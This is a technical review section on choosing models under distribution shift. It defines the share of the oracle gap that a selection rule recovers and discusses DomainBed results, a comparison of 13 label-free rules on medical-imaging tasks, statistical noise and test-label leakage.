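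Developers who merge models still have to choose a merging method and mixing weights. *χ₀* (2026), a study of robot control, notes that they often do this with ID measures, which may miss the relevant shift. It instead bases the choice on recordings of robots recovering from unfamiliar situations. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) searches for the best mixing weights for CLIP, a model trained on images and text, by testing them on a small sample of shifted data. The search substantially improved accuracy on the rest of the shifted data, but it requires validation data from a shift similar to the target's.

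## How close the rules come to the best available model

Selection rules, including those that average several models, are easier to compare when each gain is expressed as a share of the oracle gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the usual choice and the best candidate. A gain of one point closes half of a two-point gap but only 5% of a 20-point gap.

### The recovered share

Take the OOD accuracy of three choices from the same pool of candidates: the model that training-domain validation picks (A_val), the one that the rule picks (A_rule) and the one that oracle validation picks (A_oracle). The share of the gap that the rule recovers is

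(A_rule − A_val) / (A_oracle − A_val).

If the baseline model is 70% accurate, the rule's choice 73% and the best available model 78%, the rule recovers three of the eight percentage points between the baseline and the best model, or 37.5%. If the rule's choice were only 68% accurate, its share would be −25%.

The measure is unreliable when the gap is tiny. On a second dataset, where validation gives 70.0% and the oracle 70.2%, a rule that reaches 70.5% recovers 250% of the gap. Averaging the two datasets' shares gives a meaningless 144%. It is better to divide the total gain by the total gap, which gives 3.5 out of 8.2 points, or 43%.

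The share also depends on the pool of candidate models. Adding an excellent model that no rule selects widens the gap and lowers every rule's share. Shares from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

Some studies define the best model differently. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) defines it as the run with the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on shifted images. This can favour a weak model, because a run that drops from 60% to 58% beats one that drops from 99% to 80%, though most developers would want the second.

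### Why the oracle is not a true ceiling

DomainBed limits its oracle to 20 models per method, all at their final checkpoint. Training-domain validation can also pick an earlier checkpoint, so it sometimes finds a better model. In the published DomainBed results, IRM averages 61.6% over the five photograph and drawing datasets with training-domain validation and 60.6% with the oracle. Most of the drop comes from DomainNet, where IRM's results varied a lot between repeated searches. On OfficeHome, 11 of the 15 methods in these results also score lower with the oracle. When the oracle scores lower, the gap is negative and the recovered share has no sensible meaning.

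An oracle's score can also be too high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided one source of this error by choosing models on 20% of the test domain's data and scoring them on the other 80%. Some later studies choose and score on the same data, so the chosen model's score is partly luck. Suppose 20 models are all truly 85% accurate and make independent mistakes. On a test set of 100 cases, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 92% on average. The oracle would then appear about seven points better than a rule that doesn't use the test labels, even though all 20 models are equally accurate.

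### How much ERM could gain on DomainBed

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Oracle validation | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.6% | 0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.7% | 1.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 66.4% | −0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 53.0% | 6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.3% | 0.4 |
| Average | 63.3% | 65.0% | 1.7 |

TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife-camera images, accounts for about 80% of the total gap. On the other four datasets the average gap is 0.4 points, so a better selection rule could gain little there, at least when measured against this oracle. All 15 methods have a gap on TerraIncognita, from 2.9 points for IRM to 9.8 for MMD training. For ERM, the gap ranges from 3.2 to 9.6 points depending on which camera location is unseen.

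The dataset averages also hide some gains and losses on individual domains. On VLCS, the oracle's choice is 3.6 points better than ordinary validation's on one domain and 2.5 points worse on another.

These results come from older ResNet-50 networks. Comparable oracle figures for today's large pretrained networks on DomainBed are hard to find, but recent work in other fields still reports substantial gaps. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* compares the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy to the one from the same run that does best on the target. In one setting, the ResNet-SE-5 network was 1.03 points below ERM when checkpoints were chosen by validation accuracy and 2.80 points above it when they were chosen by target performance. The size of the gap varied greatly between networks, so a benchmark's selection rule can determine which training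 method appears to win. Some of the 3.8-point swing is probably luck, because the oracle takes the highest of up to 100 target scores per run.

### Comparisons of validation protocols

The original DomainBed study is still one of the largest comparisons of selection protocols by researchers who invented none of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven datasets. Leave-one-domain-out validation gave lower average accuracy than training-domain validation for all nine methods. Colored MNIST widens the gap, because holding out one of its two training domains leaves only one to train on. Without that dataset, leave-one-domain-out validation was still worse for every method, by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

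For ERM, the averages over the remaining six datasets were 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 70.7% with the oracle. Leave-one-domain-out validation was therefore worse than training-domain validation by about 62% of the gap between training-domain validation and the oracle, and it took several times as much computation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that training-domain validation is the right method, since no algorithm clearly beat ERM with it either.

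Zhang and colleagues tried eight training methods on their unaltered intensive-care and X-ray data. Choosing models by validation on the training domains gave a higher AUROC than choosing them by validation on a separate hospital or region in 19 of 24 comparisons, though most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The separate region helped a great deal in the experiment with a misleading copy of the outcome, but only when the copy was very accurate in training. The table gives ERM's AUROC in the test region.

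| How often the copy was wrong in training, on average | Training-domain validation | Separate region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

ERM reached about 0.87 without the copy. The separate region therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the damage in the first row and almost none in the second.

*OoD-Bench* is less useful here than its size suggests. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the new data contain features that were absent from training, from correlation shift, where familiar features relate differently to the label. They found that most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two. However, they used test-domain labels to choose models for two of the three correlation-shift datasets and none of the four diversity-shift datasets. A method that needs careful tuning may therefore look better suited to correlation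 shift only because it had better validation data there.

### Thirteen rules on medical images

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of rules that use no target labels. They tested 13 rules on 11 tasks, each with a shift between two datasets. Five tasks involved detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, four involved detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and two involved detecting glaucoma in different kinds of eye image.

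The candidates came from ten training methods that use labelled data from one dataset and unlabelled data from the target. Each task used eight or nine of these methods, with three penalty strengths per method and 50 checkpoints per run, so there were at least 1,200 checkpoints to choose from. Including repeats, the study covers more than 80,000 trained models.

The table averages the results over the 11 tasks. Accuracy means balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on ill and healthy patients, so guessing scores 50%. The recovered shares come from the totals over all tasks, with ordinary validation on the labelled training dataset as the baseline.

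| How to pick the model | Target accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 73.3% | 0% |
| DEV-N, a variant of deep embedded validation | 74.2% | 8% |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | 73.2% | 0% |
| InfoMax (confident, varied predictions) | 71.5% | −16% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 69.4% | −35% |
| Nuclear norm of the predictions | 67.4% | −52% |
| Entropy (confidence alone) | 54.1% | −170% |
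| Best of the 13 rules for each task, in hindsight | 78.2% | 44% |
| Oracle | 84.5% | 100% |

Of the 12 alternatives to ordinary validation, only DEV-N did better on average. The nuclear norm, the strongest measure in Deng and colleagues' own tests, did worse than ordinary validation by half the gap between ordinary validation and the best available model, mainly because of two brain-scan tasks. Choosing by confidence alone gave 50.0% on four tasks, the score a model gets by giving every patient the same answer.

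Eight of the 13 rules came first or tied for first on at least one task. Importance-weighted validation was the best rule on one of the brain-scan tasks, for example, despite its poor average. Picking the right rule for each task would have recovered 44% of the gap, but the developer would need target labels to know which rule that was.

These failures occur partly because a rule's scores may not be comparable between training methods. Some methods train a model to make confident predictions on the target, so a rule that scores confidence will rate their models highly whether or not the predictions are right. On one eye-image task, the nuclear norm ranked one method's checkpoints well, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but ranked another's in partly reversed order, with a correlation of −0.42.

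Ordinary validation has a similar problem. On one brain-scan task, its rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.57 among the checkpoints of a single method, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten highest-scoring checkpoints from each method. Some of that drop is expected, because pooling only high-scoring checkpoints leaves less variation to explain.

A larger pool can therefore lead to a worse choice. A developer who trained on the labelled dataset alone, with no adaptation method, and used ordinary validation would have averaged 73.8%, slightly more than ordinary validation achieved with the whole pool. A developer who chose the CDAN method in advance and used InfoMax to pick among its checkpoints would have averaged 76.5% and recovered 29% of the gap. That pairing is known to be good only in hindsight, but the comparison suggests that fixing the training method first is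 safer than letting a rule choose between methods.

The gap also appears with newer networks. On one X-ray task, the best rule in hindsight trailed the oracle by 10.6 points with ResNet-50, 7.6 with ConvNeXt and 6.1 with DeiT, a vision transformer.

Xiong and colleagues choose the oracle model and score it on the same data, which for the brain scans covers only about 100 patients, so the ten-point gap on those tasks is probably overstated. Chance has less effect on the X-ray and eye datasets, which have between 5,900 and 26,700 images each, and the average gaps there are still 13 and 10 points.

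### Combining the choices, or buying a few labels

Xiong and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of the checkpoints that the rules picked, one per rule from each method. This ensemble scored 78.0% on average and recovered 42% of the gap. It beat ordinary validation on all 11 tasks, by 0.4 to 8.7 points, and was far more consistent than any single rule.

The smallest gain came on an X-ray task where most of the selected checkpoints were poor. The ensemble scored 55.1% there, against 82.9% for the oracle. The ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train models with every method.

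On the same X-ray task, labelling 1% of the target's validation images and picking the checkpoint that did best on them gave 77.1%. Across all tasks, the smallest labelling budget (five brain scans, or 1% of the images) recovered 14% of the gap, and the largest (25 scans, or 5%) recovered 55%. These figures are slightly inflated because the labelled cases were also used for scoring. For the brain scans, the largest budget made up about a quarter of the scoring data.

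### Rules without an independent test

Many of the rules in earlier sections seem to have no independent head-to-head comparison, and the evidence for them comes from their inventors. These rules are ranking finished models by a quantile of their risks, the scores based on feature variation, domain distance or calibration in each domain, PAIR-s, and STAMP. Other researchers have tested average thresholded confidence and agreement on the line, but mostly in papers that proposed a competing measure.

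One physics result is relevant to rules that reward stability. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) considers models that learn to estimate energies from one set of events and must then do so for another. The developer must choose how strongly training pushes the two sets' features together. On a case where the true energies were known, the study ranked several label-free signals by how well they predicted success. The signal that measured a single model's stability failed because a confidently wrong model can also be perfectly stable.

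### Small gains and large noise

Most gains that inventors report for combined scores are below two points, which is often within the noise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the hyperparameter search. In the published DomainBed results, the standard error for ERM on TerraIncognita is 1.8 points with training-domain validation. If the errors on the five datasets are independent, the standard error is about 0.4 points for ERM's overall average and about 0.5 for the difference between two equally noisy methods.

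A difference of less than a point could easily be chance. A rule that closed a quarter of ERM's gap would gain about 0.4 points, and researchers would need roughly 19 repetitions instead of three for that gain to reach two standard errors. They need fewer if they apply both rules to the same trained models, because lucky and unlucky training runs then affect both.

Even DEV-N's lead over ordinary validation is uncertain, although both rules chose from the same checkpoints. The lead averages 0.9 points over the 11 medical tasks, with a standard error of about 0.6, and half of it comes from one eye-image task. The ensemble's lead averages 4.7 points, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

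### How test data gets into the comparison

Comparisons are also unreliable when researchers have used test labels somewhere in the process, most simply to select the baseline models. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chooses its own models on VLCS and TerraIncognita by the nuclear norm, without labels, but compares them with published results from models that other researchers selected using target labels. This makes the competing methods look better than a developer without those labels could expect.

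Test labels can also influence the range of settings that researchers search. Suppose four penalty strengths give test accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70% and 72%. Picking one at random gives 63% on average, nine points below the oracle. If researchers drop the first two strengths because earlier papers found they did badly on the test domain, a random pick averages 71%, and any rule will come within two points of the oracle. This improvement comes from test labels, but the rule gets credit for it. EQRM's very high values of α on Colored MNIST came from a range set this way, and many default ranges probably have a similar history.

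Choosing a rule can also leak information. The physics study discarded signals that failed on a case with known answers. This is a reasonable first screen, but the surviving signals need testing on other data. To address this problem, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* reports rules fixed in advance, which use only the original training and validation data, separately from rules chosen for their results on a different labelled shift.

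Pretraining is harder to control. A network pretrained on billions of web images may have been trained on a benchmark's test images, or many like them. Even with ordinary pretraining on photographs, some "unseen" domains are fairly similar to the pretraining data. A model trained with ERM on three of the PACS domains and tested on the fourth is 97.2% accurate if the fourth is photographs and 79.3% if it is sketches. When pretraining has already covered a domain, nearly every candidate does well on it, so the oracle gap is small and almost any rule will seem to work.
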